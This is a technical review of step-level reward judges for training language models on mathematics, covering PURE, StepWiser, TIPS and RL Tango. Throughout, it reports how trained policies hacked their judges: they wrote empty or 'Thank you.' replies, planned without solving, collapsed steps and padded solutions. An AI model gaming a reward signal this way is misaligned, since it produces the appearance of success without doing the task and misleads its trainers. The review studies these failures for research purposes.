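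The AMC23 score accounts for most of the best run's lead. AMC23 has only 40 problems, and the same policy solved nine fewer of them (60.0%) with either reward alone. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0, against 45.3 for the answer check and 45.4 for the judge. The combination's advantage looks more reliable for the other two policies, where it still leads the answer check by about 3.5 points when AMC23 is excluded.

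All of these scores come from each run's best saved checkpoint. This matters most for the judge-only runs, which later collapsed. To stop such a run when its accuracy peaked, a developer would need to test it on some problems with known answers.

Cheng and colleagues also report that training with the judge needed only about 30% as many updates as training with the answer check to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Comparing by updates can be misleading, however. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward based on how often sampled continuations of a partial solution succeed. Training with this reward scored 1.5 points higher than outcome-only GRPO after equal numbers of updates, but 7.8 points lower after equal training time. A classifier judge takes much less compute than this reward because it processes each solution once and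 generates no text, so some of PURE's saving would probably remain if training were measured in hours.

The paper's clearest result comes from comparing the sum with the minimum, because the judge and the data stayed the same. With the sum, training collapsed at update 25, with or without the answer check on a tenth of the problems. By update 80, average accuracy was about 30%, well below where the policy had started. Training with the minimum was still stable after 200 updates, with or without the check.

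With the judge alone, that stability ended at update 270, when the judge's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Reward hacking occurred in every run that used only the judge, and Cheng and colleagues concluded, as DeepSeek had, that it was inevitable in such runs.

### How the policies gamed the judge

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies earned high scores without solving problems.

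**Thinking without solving.** In one problem, the policy had to find the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. It wrote seven steps with titles such as "Explore Angle Relationships Using Multiple-Angle Identities" and never calculated anything. Summing the step scores encourages this when planning steps score higher than attempts at a solution. Taking the minimum instead largely removes the incentive.

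**Some policies stopped writing blank lines, which the judge uses to separate steps.** One wrote a whole geometry solution as a single step and got √545, about 23.3, for a length that is really 30. This happened because an early method of calculating advantages subtracted a baseline, the group's average score per step, once for every step. If two solutions have the same minimum score of 0.5 and the baseline is 0.05, a four-step solution keeps 0.5 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.3 and a ten-step solution keeps 0, so the policy learns to use fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and scaling it by the maximum length of a response.

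When the judge was the only source of reward, the most common failure was an irrelevant or empty reply, and every long run ended in it. Some policies answered mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The judge scores each step from the problem and the text so far, and has no information about whether more follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error and would be harmless as the opening of a full solution. Using the minimum step score as the reward doesn't prevent this failure, because a reply with a single harmless step has a high minimum.

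Training also collapsed in a run that used the answer check on a tenth of the problems, after Cheng and colleagues had doubled the weight of the judge's scores. At update 361, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check. The judge did not give them lower scores, because its training data had no such examples, and training had collapsed by update 365. Giving zero reward to repetitive solutions barely helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

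### Independent reruns

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran PURE's code with the same three policies and two new classifier judges. Both judges started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and learned from the solutions in PRM800K. The supervised judge also learned from the human step labels, while the unsupervised judge learned instead from the probabilities that the original language model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. The researchers repeated every combination of judge and policy three times.

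All three policies hacked the supervised judge, even when the answer check was added on a tenth of the problems. With the judge alone, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at around update 30, Qwen2.5-Math-7B in fewer than 50 updates, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after several hundred. The policies eventually wrote empty or nearly empty replies, which the judge scored at about 0.65. Adding the answer check did not reliably delay the collapse, and in one comparison the collapse came earlier with it.

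This weakens PURE's most practical claim, that checking a tenth of the answers is enough to keep training stable. A rough calculation suggests why it might not be. The judge's reward and the answer reward had equal weight. If a policy that can solve 70% of the problems stops trying to answer them, it loses an average of 0.7 in answer reward on the tenth that are checked, or 0.07 per problem overall. Suppose the lowest step score in its real solutions averages 0.5. Replacing them with empty replies that the judge scores at 0.65 gains 0.15 per problem, about twice the loss. If every answer were checked, the loss would be 0.7 per problem, more than the gain. Whether a tenth is enough therefore depends on how highly the judge scores an empty reply.

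The unsupervised judge was harder to hack. Both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed 532 updates with this judge and no answer check, showed no sign of hacking, and did somewhat better than with the answer check alone. The 1.5B policy's advantage averaged about four points over three benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B did hack the judge, from around update 100, but in a milder way. When asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that the equation splits into two cases, wrote them down and stopped without solving them, and the judge gave this reply a score of 0.99.

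To find the source of the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another judge by ordinary supervised learning on labels from the unsupervised one. Qwen2.5-7B hacked it too, by writing a full solution as one long step, but the empty replies did not return. The pattern of the labels therefore seems to matter more than the training method. The unsupervised judge averages only about 48 on ProcessBench, nine points below Cheng and colleagues' judge, so skill at finding the first error is a poor guide to how long a judge will remain usable as a reward.

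Cheng and colleagues' own judge failed much sooner in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which used it to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base without answer labels. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by update 20, then fell to zero at around update 40. Training with two other step judges also collapsed within 30 to 40 updates. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits PURE's minimum with suppressing reward hacking, but these reruns support the narrower claim that the minimum stops policies from gaining reward by padding. PURE's run on the judge alone, which lasted 270 updates, looks like one of the better outcomes.

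### "Reward Under Attack"

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a policy would exploit a step judge. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a judge's scores as the reward. One run used the last step's score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will succeed. The other used the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error.

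With the Skywork judge, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the thirty problems.

Tiwari and colleagues then measured how much of the increase came from style. They had the trained policy solve problems from AIME 2025, which it had not trained on, and used GPT-4o to reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained policy, and 0.472 for the trained policy after its solutions were reworded. Training had added 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%, which is the figure Gupta and Joshi cite in their review. Rewording alone does not seem to explain the drop, since it lowered a larger Skywork judge's scores on ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average.

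The other 57% of the gain remained after the wording changed, so it depends on something in the content. But it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because the policy was still getting almost every problem wrong. The judge may have preferred longer arguments or more ambitious methods.

The run with the Qwen judge failed faster. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%, and the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Another test in the paper helps explain why the judge gave that sentence full marks. The judge is good at catching contradictions, but the sentence contains no mathematics that could contradict anything. In the test, the judge's score fell by 0.85 on average when the researchers changed the numbers in a problem so that the solution no longer matched it, but by only 0.07 when they removed the problem altogether.

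Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for token strings that raise a judge's score on flawed solutions. They found some that worked well on the small Skywork judge but none that worked on the Qwen judge.

### Why PURE's policies improved first

The two papers seem to reach different conclusions about whether a policy can learn from a classifier judge, but they report the same kind of failure. The Qwen judge's reward was the minimum step score, as in PURE, and the policy still collapsed. PURE spreads the minimum over the steps, while Tiwari and colleagues gave each solution a single reward, but this difference hardly matters when a reply has only one step. "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." is the same kind of exploit as "Thank you." The initial gains of up to ten points by PURE's policies still need explaining.

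The missing answer check can't be the reason, because PURE's judge-only runs had none either. The missing check does explain why nothing stopped the collapse once it began. But adding one would have done little for Tiwari and colleagues' policy. At 3% accuracy, all eight rollouts in a group would fail 78% of the time, so the check would usually give no signal, and an empty reply would lose almost no reward from it.

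The policy's weakness probably matters more. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct can solve hardly any AIME problems, so its attempts contain errors and score badly. It can't realistically raise its reward by getting better at mathematics, but it can change its style or say nothing. PURE's policies started with accuracies of 61% to 72% on MATH-500 and trained on similar problems. They often produced both good and bad solutions to the same problem, so the judge could reward the good ones. The judges were probably also less reliable on AIME. PURE's judge scored 69.0 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench but only 48.4 on OlympiadBench.

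A stronger policy and easier problems don't guarantee success, though. Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE's policies and problems, and their supervised judge still failed within 50 updates in two out of three cases. Those conditions seem to let a policy improve before it finds an exploit, but how soon it finds one depends heavily on the judge.

The stress test's thirty problems are too few to measure small improvements in accuracy. The experiment also had no outcome-only run for comparison, so it can't show that an answer reward would have taught this policy more. But the small training set did not cause the exploit with the Qwen judge. The same empty sentence can open a reply to any problem, and policies trained on thousands of problems found similar replies.

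The experiments mostly support DeepSeek's warning about using judges of this kind as the only reward. Training collapsed after anywhere from 30 to several hundred updates, and only the unsupervised judge completed whole runs without a collapse, which it did with two of its three policies. Tiwari and colleagues recommend testing a judge in a short reinforcement learning run before relying on it, and combining it with a check on the outcome. The first recommendation takes little compute and seems clearly right, since ProcessBench scores did little to predict any of these failures.

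### What carries over to generative judges

Cheng and colleagues hoped that generative judges would solve the problem of empty replies. A judge that reads the complete solution before giving its verdicts can notice that the solution stops after one sentence. This advantage comes from seeing the whole solution, so a generative judge that sees only the steps so far could approve the same opening for the same reason.

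Replacing the classifier with a capable language model is not enough either. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a policy trained with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model, as the judge of whether its answers were correct. Training collapsed, and the policy produced only short openings such as "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge accepted as correct. This judge assessed answers rather than steps, but the exploit is nearly word for word the one Tiwari and colleagues found.

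The arithmetic of credit assignment is the same for generative judges. Summing or averaging step scores rewards padding, and *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that policies have inflated their step counts against generative judges too. PURE's rule would need some adjustment, because many generative judges only label each step correct or wrong instead of giving it a graded score. If a correct step counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, every step of a flawed solution has a return of 0, and the rule no longer singles out the wrong step. Scoring wrong steps as −1 would let the rule identify them again.

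None of these studies trained a policy with PURE's rule and a judge that writes out its reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues also did not try their rewording test on such a judge, so it is unclear whether giving reasons makes a judge less susceptible to style or gives the policy more to exploit.

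## StepWiser: choosing training examples with a judge that reasons about each step

Xiong and colleagues trained StepWiser, a judge that writes out its reasoning about a step before giving a verdict. They used it to select some of a policy's own correct solutions, then fine-tuned the policy on them in a single round, which helped the policy improve. They used reinforcement learning only to train the judge. The fair baseline is therefore fine-tuning on solutions chosen by their final answers alone, and the experiment does not show whether using StepWiser's verdicts as rewards would improve on outcome-only reinforcement learning.

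### Dividing a solution into chunks

Many step judges, including the one in PURE, treat a blank line as the end of a step. Language models tend to put blank lines around equations, so a phrase like "for the second term, we have" and the equation it introduces become separate steps, which are hard to judge on their own.

Xiong and colleagues taught the policy to mark its own steps, which they call chunks. A chunk should serve one purpose, follow one line of logic, and end when the work enters a new phase, such as when it moves from finding an answer to checking it. To make training examples, they had the policy solve 20,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection of mathematics problems, and kept up to four correct solutions to each. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, then marked the chunks in these solutions. The researchers discarded any marked solution in which the original text had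 changed and fine-tuned the policy on the rest.

After that, the 7-billion-parameter policy (a version of Qwen2.5) averaged 6.8 chunks per solution, down from 9.9 steps, and its accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 73.3%. Fewer steps require fewer labels, and longer steps also seem easier to judge. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the judge scored 36.1 on ProcessBench after training on chunks and 32.4 after training on steps split at blank lines.

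The researchers did not try this on models that reason at length before answering. Splitting those models' solutions at blank lines produces more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each, and labelling them was beyond the team's budget.

### Sixteen attempts from every chunk

The labels came from a program. Xiong and colleagues chose 40,000 problems that the policy solved in some of 16 attempts but not in all of them. They then stopped each solution after every chunk and had the policy finish it 16 times from that point. An answer check counted the successes. The estimated chance of success after chunk i is

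Q_i = (completions with the right answer) / 16

They tried three rules for turning these estimates into labels. A chunk is good if it meets the condition, and bad otherwise.

- Abs-Q: Q_i > 0
- Rel-Effective: Q_i + α·(B_i − B_(i−1)) > 0, where B_i = 1 − (1 − Q_i)^n
- Rel-Ratio: Q_i / Q_(i−1) > γ

Rel-Effective combines the current chance of success with the change in B_i, the chance that at least one of n completions succeeds. B_i is the more lenient measure because only one completion has to succeed. For the 7B model, the researchers used n = 4, α = 0.8 and γ = 0.7.

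Suppose 12 of the 16 completions succeed before a chunk and 6 succeed after it. Abs-Q labels the chunk good because one success after it is enough. Rel-Ratio labels it bad because the ratio, 0.375/0.75 = 0.5, is below 0.7. With Rel-Effective, B falls from 0.996 to 0.847 and the total is 0.375 − 0.8 × 0.149 = 0.256, so Rel-Effective labels the chunk good. The table shows the same calculations for other cases.

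| Successes before and after | Abs-Q | Rel-Effective | Rel-Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, then 9 | good | good | good |
| 12, then 6 | good | good | bad |
| 12, then 3 | good | bad | bad |
| 12, then 0 | bad | bad | bad |
| 4, then 2 | good | bad | bad |

Rel-Effective allows a fall from 12 successes in 16 to 6, but not from 4 to 2, although both halve the chance of success. A policy that gets four tries will still usually solve the problem if it succeeds 6 times in 16, but usually won't if it succeeds only 2 times in 16.

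Sixteen completions give a rough estimate of the success rate, and the relative rules depend on two such estimates. If a chunk makes no difference and the true success rate is 50% before and after it, the ratio of the estimates will still be 0.7 or lower about 17% of the time by chance, and Rel-Ratio will label the chunk bad. With a threshold of 1, this would happen 57% of the time.

That probably helps explain why a strict threshold worked badly in *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used nearly the same ratio rule to train another judge that writes out its reasoning. That judge scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with a threshold of 0.8, 72.3 with a threshold of 1, and 73.2 with the absolute rule.

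### What the labels measure

More completions would reduce the noise, but they would still estimate the policy's chance of reaching the answer. A step judge should instead assess whether the current step is correct, a distinction Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. A policy can make a mistake, notice it and still reach the answer, which gives the wrong step a good label. It can also write a correct step and then fail at a harder step later, which gives the correct step a bad label.

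These mismatches are common. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared labels from completions with human labels on the same steps. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the completions and a step was labeled good if at least one of them reached the right answer, the labels agreed on 61% of steps. Using a 32-billion-parameter model raised agreement only to 63%. Xie and colleagues then used a language model to find completions that reached the right answer by openly correcting the step, and counted those as failures. This raised agreement for the 7B model to between 68% and 71%, depending on which model checked the completions.

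Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on the judge. They trained the same 7B classifier on three kinds of labels:

| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| A language model's verdicts | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 |

Completions did worst of the three overall despite the large dataset, mostly because of the olympiad problems. They did best on grade-school problems. A policy gives fairly accurate labels when it can nearly always finish a correct solution, which a 7B model in 2025 could do for grade-school arithmetic but not for olympiad mathematics.

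StepWiser's relative rules fix only part of this. If the policy almost always catches a certain mistake later, its chance of success barely changes, and Rel-Ratio labels the mistaken chunk good. The judge is also instructed to check whether the chunk contains any explicit error, but its reward depends on how the chance of success changed. This mismatch may help, because the noise in the labels is probably harder to learn for a judge that has to base its verdict on specific errors.

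### Training the judge

The judge receives the problem, the solution so far and a new chunk. It writes an analysis, ends it with "Positive" or "Negative", and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the chunk's label. Xiong and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO on four attempts per chunk, for 800 updates.

Early runs had two problems. With the 1.5B model, Abs-Q labeled 70.2% of chunks good, so a judge could get an average reward of 0.7 by approving everything. The researchers discarded chunks from the larger class until there were equal numbers of good and bad chunks. The judge also soon gave the same verdict in all four attempts, which left GRPO no differences to learn from, and progress stopped after about 200 updates. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 reduced this second problem by letting unlikely text gain probability faster.

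Labelling for the 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors, and training the judge took another 5 days. Together, these steps used about 152 processor-days, or 3,650 processor-hours, before policy training on the judge's verdicts could begin, and neither step is needed when examples are chosen by final answer.

### How good the judge was

On ProcessBench, StepWiser clearly beat classifiers that learned from the same labels. The scores are for the 7B model.

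| Labels | Classifier | StepWiser |
|---|---|---|
| Abs-Q | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Rel-Effective | 39.7 | 61.9 |
| Rel-Ratio | 35.7 | 60.5 |

(A more detailed listing in the same paper gives slightly different classifier scores, such as 38.7 in place of 39.7. The gap stays above 20 points for both relative rules.)

The relative rules raised the reasoning judge's score by seven or eight points but hardly changed the classifiers' scores. They also didn't help the 1.5B version of StepWiser, which scored between 34.8 and 36.2 under any of the three rules.

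Unlike the classifiers, StepWiser writes out its reasoning and is trained with reinforcement learning. To separate the effects of these two changes, Xiong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a judge that gives only a verdict. With Rel-Ratio labels at 7B, the classifier scored 35.7, the verdict-only judge 47.9 and the full judge 60.5, so each change contributed about half of the gain. At 1.5B, the scores were 24.1, 34.3 and 36.2. Written reasoning added only 1.9 points there, perhaps because the smaller model's reasoning is less useful.

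At 1.5B parameters, a judge trained to write out its reasoning without reinforcement learning scored 23.1, slightly worse than the plain classifier. It was fine-tuned on a fixed set of its own analyses that had reached the right verdict.

Balancing the labels mattered as much as the reasoning. Without balancing, the 7B judge's score also fell to 47.9, this time because it had learned to approve too much. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy on error-free solutions rose from 80.0% to 95.5%, while its accuracy on flawed ones fell from 66.5% to 42.5%.

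Xiong and colleagues take these results as evidence that online training, in which the judge keeps learning from fresh attempts, is critical. That is harder to accept as a general rule because GenPRM's 7B judge, which they left out of their comparison table, scored 75.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on 23,000 examples. A version without written reasoning scored 60.0, which supports their other claim, that written reasoning helps the judge.

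GenPRM had advantages that StepWiser lacked. Its 7B judge started from a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the judge's training analyses, and Zhao and colleagues discarded about half the candidate solutions because a language model's verdicts disagreed with the labels from completions. A judge that learns from a stronger model's analyses apparently does not need reinforcement learning. StepWiser could imitate only its own analyses, and for the 1.5B model those were not good enough.

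### How the judge chose the examples

The policy first wrote several solutions to each problem, and the answer check removed those with wrong answers. StepWiser then judged every chunk of the remaining solutions. For each problem, the researchers kept the solution with the best average verdict, and they fine-tuned the 7B policy on these solutions. Without the judge, this method is close to the expert iteration that Uesato and colleagues used in 2022.

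Suppose three solutions to a problem all reach the right answer, and each chunk scores 1 if the judge approves it and 0 if the judge rejects it. A solution with all six chunks approved averages 1, one with five of six approved averages 0.83, and one with three of five approved averages 0.6. The policy learns from the first because it has the highest average. The judge helps choose among correct solutions only when it rejects at least one chunk, because solutions whose chunks all pass have the same average.

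Xiong and colleagues tested the fine-tuned policies on MATH-500 and on 1,000 NuminaMath problems that they had held out:

| How the training examples were chosen | MATH-500 | Held-out problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.6 | 44.6 | 60.1 |
| Correct answer | 76.6 | 45.2 | 60.9 |
| Correct answer and best classifier | 78.2 | 45.7 | 61.9 |
| Correct answer and StepWiser | 79.4 | 46.7 | 63.0 |

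A model trained on examples chosen by StepWiser scores 2.1 points higher on average than one trained on examples chosen by final answer alone. It solves 14 more problems out of 500 on one test set and 15 more out of 1,000 on the other.

This is only slightly above what chance could produce. With test sets of these sizes, a single score has a standard error of about 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 1.6 on the held-out set. If the two policies' results were independent, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, but they answered the same problems, so the real error is smaller. For example, if one policy was right and the other wrong on 15% of the problems, it would be about 1.1 points. The lead over answer-based selection is then between one and two standard errors, and the 1.1-point lead over the best classifier is at most about one.

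The pattern across judges is somewhat more convincing, because all three versions of StepWiser produced better policies than all three classifiers on both tests. But the policies answered the same test problems, once each, and Xiong and colleagues report no spread over repeated fine-tuning runs. The effect is probably real but small. Choosing among correct solutions should first improve the soundness of the reasoning, but the researchers measured only final answers.

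Two other projects chose examples in a similar way. *Athena* (2025) trained a step judge for problems with images. *Athena* kept problems that the policy had solved in two to six of eight attempts, and for each one picked the correct solution whose weakest step scored highest. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) used one 7B judge both to select fine-tuning data and to supply rewards, and reports average gains of 12.1% from selecting data and 4.5% from supplying rewards. The two figures come from different training setups, so they don't show that selection is the better use of a judge.

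StepWiser can also help a policy without any further training. In one test, the policy wrote its solution in chunks, and when the judge rejected a chunk, the policy tried again from the same point, up to five times. Average accuracy on the two test sets rose from 57.4% to 63.3%, compared with 61.5% for the best classifier. The starting figure is lower than 60.1% because the policy sampled its answers at random here. The gain is larger than that from fine-tuning, but the judge has to read every chunk of every solution whenever the system is used.

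### Why one round leaves less to exploit

In continued reinforcement learning, the policy generates new solutions after every update, so it can drift towards whatever the judge overrates. In StepWiser's selection, the policy generated all its solutions before the judge evaluated any of them. The judge's mistakes could affect which solutions the policy imitated, but the policy could not adapt its solutions to those mistakes.

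The answer check also removes the worst exploits. Like the classifiers that approved "Thank you.", StepWiser is given only the problem and the solution so far, and its instructions allow chunks that contain no calculation. In one of the paper's examples, it correctly approves a chunk that only repeats from the problem that an English book weighs 3 pounds. A reply consisting of nothing else would get a perfect average, but in this setup it never reaches the judge because it contains no correct answer.

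Subtler preferences can still affect which solutions are selected. For instance, averaging the judge's scores would tend to favour solutions that happened to be padded, even though the policy had not learned to pad.

The number of rounds matters a lot, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 5% of a policy's correct solutions have a quirk that the judge always prefers, and that the judge chooses among eight correct solutions to each problem. About 34% of the chosen examples will have the quirk, because that is how often at least one of the eight has it. If the fine-tuned policy produces the quirk at that rate, a second round of selection raises the share to 96%. One round therefore limits the damage from a common quirk without preventing it. A quirk that appears once in 10,000 solutions would still be in fewer than 0.1% of the examples after one round, whereas hundreds of updates can amplify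 even a quirk that rare.

Xiong and colleagues did not use StepWiser as a reward in this experiment, so the absence of reward hacking is weak evidence about whether it would resist hacking if it were used as one.

### Does a judge need step labels?

Xiong and colleagues concluded that explicit labels for each step were critical to training a good reasoning judge. Their main evidence was a comparison with RL Tango, whose judge also assesses each step but is rewarded only for its verdict on the final answer. RL Tango's judge scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, 18 points below StepWiser. Both started from 7B Qwen2.5 models.

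A year later, in September 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reported a much better judge trained without any step labels. In its method, TIPS, the judge labels every step and predicts whether the final answer is right, but it is rewarded only for getting that prediction right. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the ProcessBench score of a judge built on Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2.

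TIPS's score of 85.2 and StepWiser's 61.9 can't settle the question because their base models differ too much. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had already learned to reason at length, and it scored almost as well as the finished StepWiser before any training as a judge. Still, training on outcomes alone did raise its score by 25 points. Better problem-solving doesn't explain that gain. In the TIPS experiments, training the related Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve problems lowered its ProcessBench score from 63.8 to 62.8, while training it with TIPS instead raised the score to 77.7.

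Written reasoning was essential here too. A version of the Instruct model that gave only labels started at 47.5 and gained 0.7 points from training. Its responses averaged 48 tokens, compared with about 1,800 for the reasoning version, so they contained almost no checking for training to reinforce.

The researchers also offer a mathematical argument. Write R for what the judge has worked out from the problem and solution before it starts writing, Z for its written reasoning, Y for the true step labels and D for whether the answer is really correct. They prove that

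I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information the reasoning contains about the step labels. The first term on the right is how uncertain the answer's correctness was before the reasoning began. The second depends on the judge's error rate e, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer if every step label were known. Suppose the first term is 1 bit and the judge errs 10% of the time, so the second term is 0.47 bits. If the step labels leave only 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the answer, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits about the labels. If they leave 0.6 bits, the bound is negative, so it doesn't show that the reasoning contains any information about them.

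The case for TIPS rests on the experiments, because the theorem does not show that the reasoning locates errors. When wrong answers come from wrong steps, stating that the answer is wrong already gives information about the steps, namely that at least one is bad. Reasoning that contained only this verdict could therefore satisfy the bound.

The trained judge's results are mostly strong. Even on olympiad problems, where the final answer is a less reliable sign of whether the steps are correct, it scored 83.5 on OlympiadBench and 80.0 on Omni-MATH, up from about 59 on each. Two annotators with doctoral-level training also checked the Instruct judge's work on 60 solutions. It correctly located the first error in 47 of them, and its explanation was also accurate in 38 of those.

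The researchers also tried TIPS on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model StepWiser was built from. Its accuracy at predicting outcomes rose quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. They suspect it learned a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved steadily at both tasks.

This suggests a way to reconcile the two papers. A model that doesn't yet check work carefully may need step labels to keep it from taking shortcuts, while a model that already does can improve from outcomes alone. If so, Xiong and colleagues were largely right about the models they used, but their conclusion applies less to newer ones. A direct test would be to train the same reasoning model once with each kind of label. The closest experiment in TIPS is a comparison with *SCAN* (2025), a method for cleaning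 up labels derived from completions. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the SCAN judge scored 61.7 and the TIPS judge scored 77.7. But the SCAN judge was a classifier, so the two judges differed in format as well as labels.

So far, TIPS is far less useful for choosing between solutions than its ProcessBench score suggests. When the judge picked one of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chosen answer was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the same judge before training. TIPS did not train a policy with its judge's verdicts either, so it is still unknown how better error-finding would affect a policy.

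The method also depends on a close connection between the steps and the outcome. It added only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average when the judge had to find an agent's first bad action. In that setting, a task can fail because the agent left out an action it needed to take.

Outcome-only training made intermediate judgments worse in a task without clear right answers. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to compare two responses by listing criteria, deciding which response was better on each, and then naming an overall winner. Rewarding only the choice of winner raised accuracy on that choice from 72.75% to 74.93%, but lowered accuracy on the individual criteria from 58.62% to 54.28%. A judge can pick a winner by length or style and then fill in the criteria to match. Chen and colleagues added guidance from reference criteria and a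 reward for agreeing with a second model that saw one criterion at a time, without the overall verdict. Accuracy rose to 65.75% on the criteria and 76.68% on the winner.

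## RL Tango: training the judge and the policy together

StepWiser judged only solutions from the policy that generated its training data. In a long reinforcement learning run, the policy's solutions keep changing, so a fixed judge can become less reliable.

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on mathematics and coding, and measured how well a judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones in pairs. A fixed judge started with high accuracy but gradually became less accurate during training, while judges that kept learning from the policy's new solutions became more accurate. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports the same pattern. When the researchers froze the judge, its error rate rose and the policy did worse on all five benchmarks.

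The steepest measured decline comes from image generation. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained an image generator against a frozen judge. As the generator changed, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and those of three outside scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan then tried retraining the judge on the generator's latest images, using the judge's own labels. The correlation recovered to 0.50 after the first refresh but was only 0.19 after the fifth. Retraining on recent images apparently doesn't help much if the failing judge labels them.

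### How Tango alternates the training

*RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes Tango, a system that alternates between training a policy and training a generative step judge. It trains the judge on the policy's current solutions, using labels that come from checking the final answer.

The policy is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the judge is Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is weaker at mathematics but can process longer texts. Zha and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on worked solutions to 113,000 problems, so that it would mark off the steps in its solutions. The judge had no such fine-tuning. It trained alone for 40 updates to learn the output format and reach reasonable accuracy, then received one update for every three of the policy's.

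For each solution, the judge writes an analysis of every step, labels the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if the final verdict agrees with the answer check, plus up to 0.8 for following the format, which includes analysing every step. The reward does not depend on whether the step labels are right.

At first, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the judge quickly learned to call everything incorrect. Zha and colleagues corrected this by giving more weight to verdicts on whichever kind of solution, right or wrong, was rarer. Each verdict's weight was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of that kind. If 10 solutions in 100 are right, a verdict on a right solution counts three times as much as one on a wrong solution. Right solutions still carry only a quarter of the total weight, so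 the two kinds are only partly balanced.

### The mixed advantage

The policy learns from both the answer check and the step labels. In a solution with K steps, each approved step earns 1/K and each rejected step earns −1/K. Tango standardises these rewards across the group and sums them from each step onwards, as DeepSeekMath did. The result is mixed with the ordinary GRPO advantage:

A = (1 − α) · A_outcome + α · A_step

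With GRPO, the weight α starts at 0.1 and decays exponentially to 0.001. Zha and colleagues wanted the judge to guide early exploration and have little influence later, when the risk of reward hacking is greater.

Suppose a group has two solutions of three steps each. One is right, and the judge approves all its steps. The other is wrong, and the judge rejects only its last step. The outcome advantages are +1 and −1. With α at 0.1, the steps of the right solution get advantages of 1.03, 0.99 and 0.94, and those of the wrong one get −1.03, −1.08 and −1.12. The rejected step's penalty is only about 9% larger than that of the approved first step. With α at 0.001, the difference almost disappears.

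The judge matters more when both answers are wrong, because the outcome advantage is zero and all of the signal comes from the step labels. At the start of training, the steps of the better solution would get 0.13, 0.09 and 0.04, and those of the worse one −0.13, −0.18 and −0.22. Much of Tango's benefit may come from such groups, although Zha and colleagues did not test them separately.

Dividing by K is meant to keep the policy from preferring more or fewer steps, but the standardisation reintroduces a preference. If the judge approves every step of two correct solutions, one with five steps and one with ten, the step rewards are 0.2 and 0.1. Standardisation turns these into +1.41 and −0.71, and summing them over each solution gives the first step +7.07 in the short solution and −7.07 in the long one. Even at a weight of 0.1, length alone contributes ±0.71 to the advantage. If the judge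 rejected every step, the longer solution would be favoured by the same amount. The effect is smaller when the labels are mixed, because the differences between labels then dominate the standard deviation.

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) also trains a policy jointly with a judge that marks each slice of the reasoning. *ScalePRM* tests a reward mixture like Tango's with a different judge and a fixed weight of 0.2 on the step rewards.

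### What Tango gained

Zha and colleagues compared Tango with outcome-only GRPO after 200 policy updates, starting both from the same fine-tuned model. A year later, *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B as both policy and judge.

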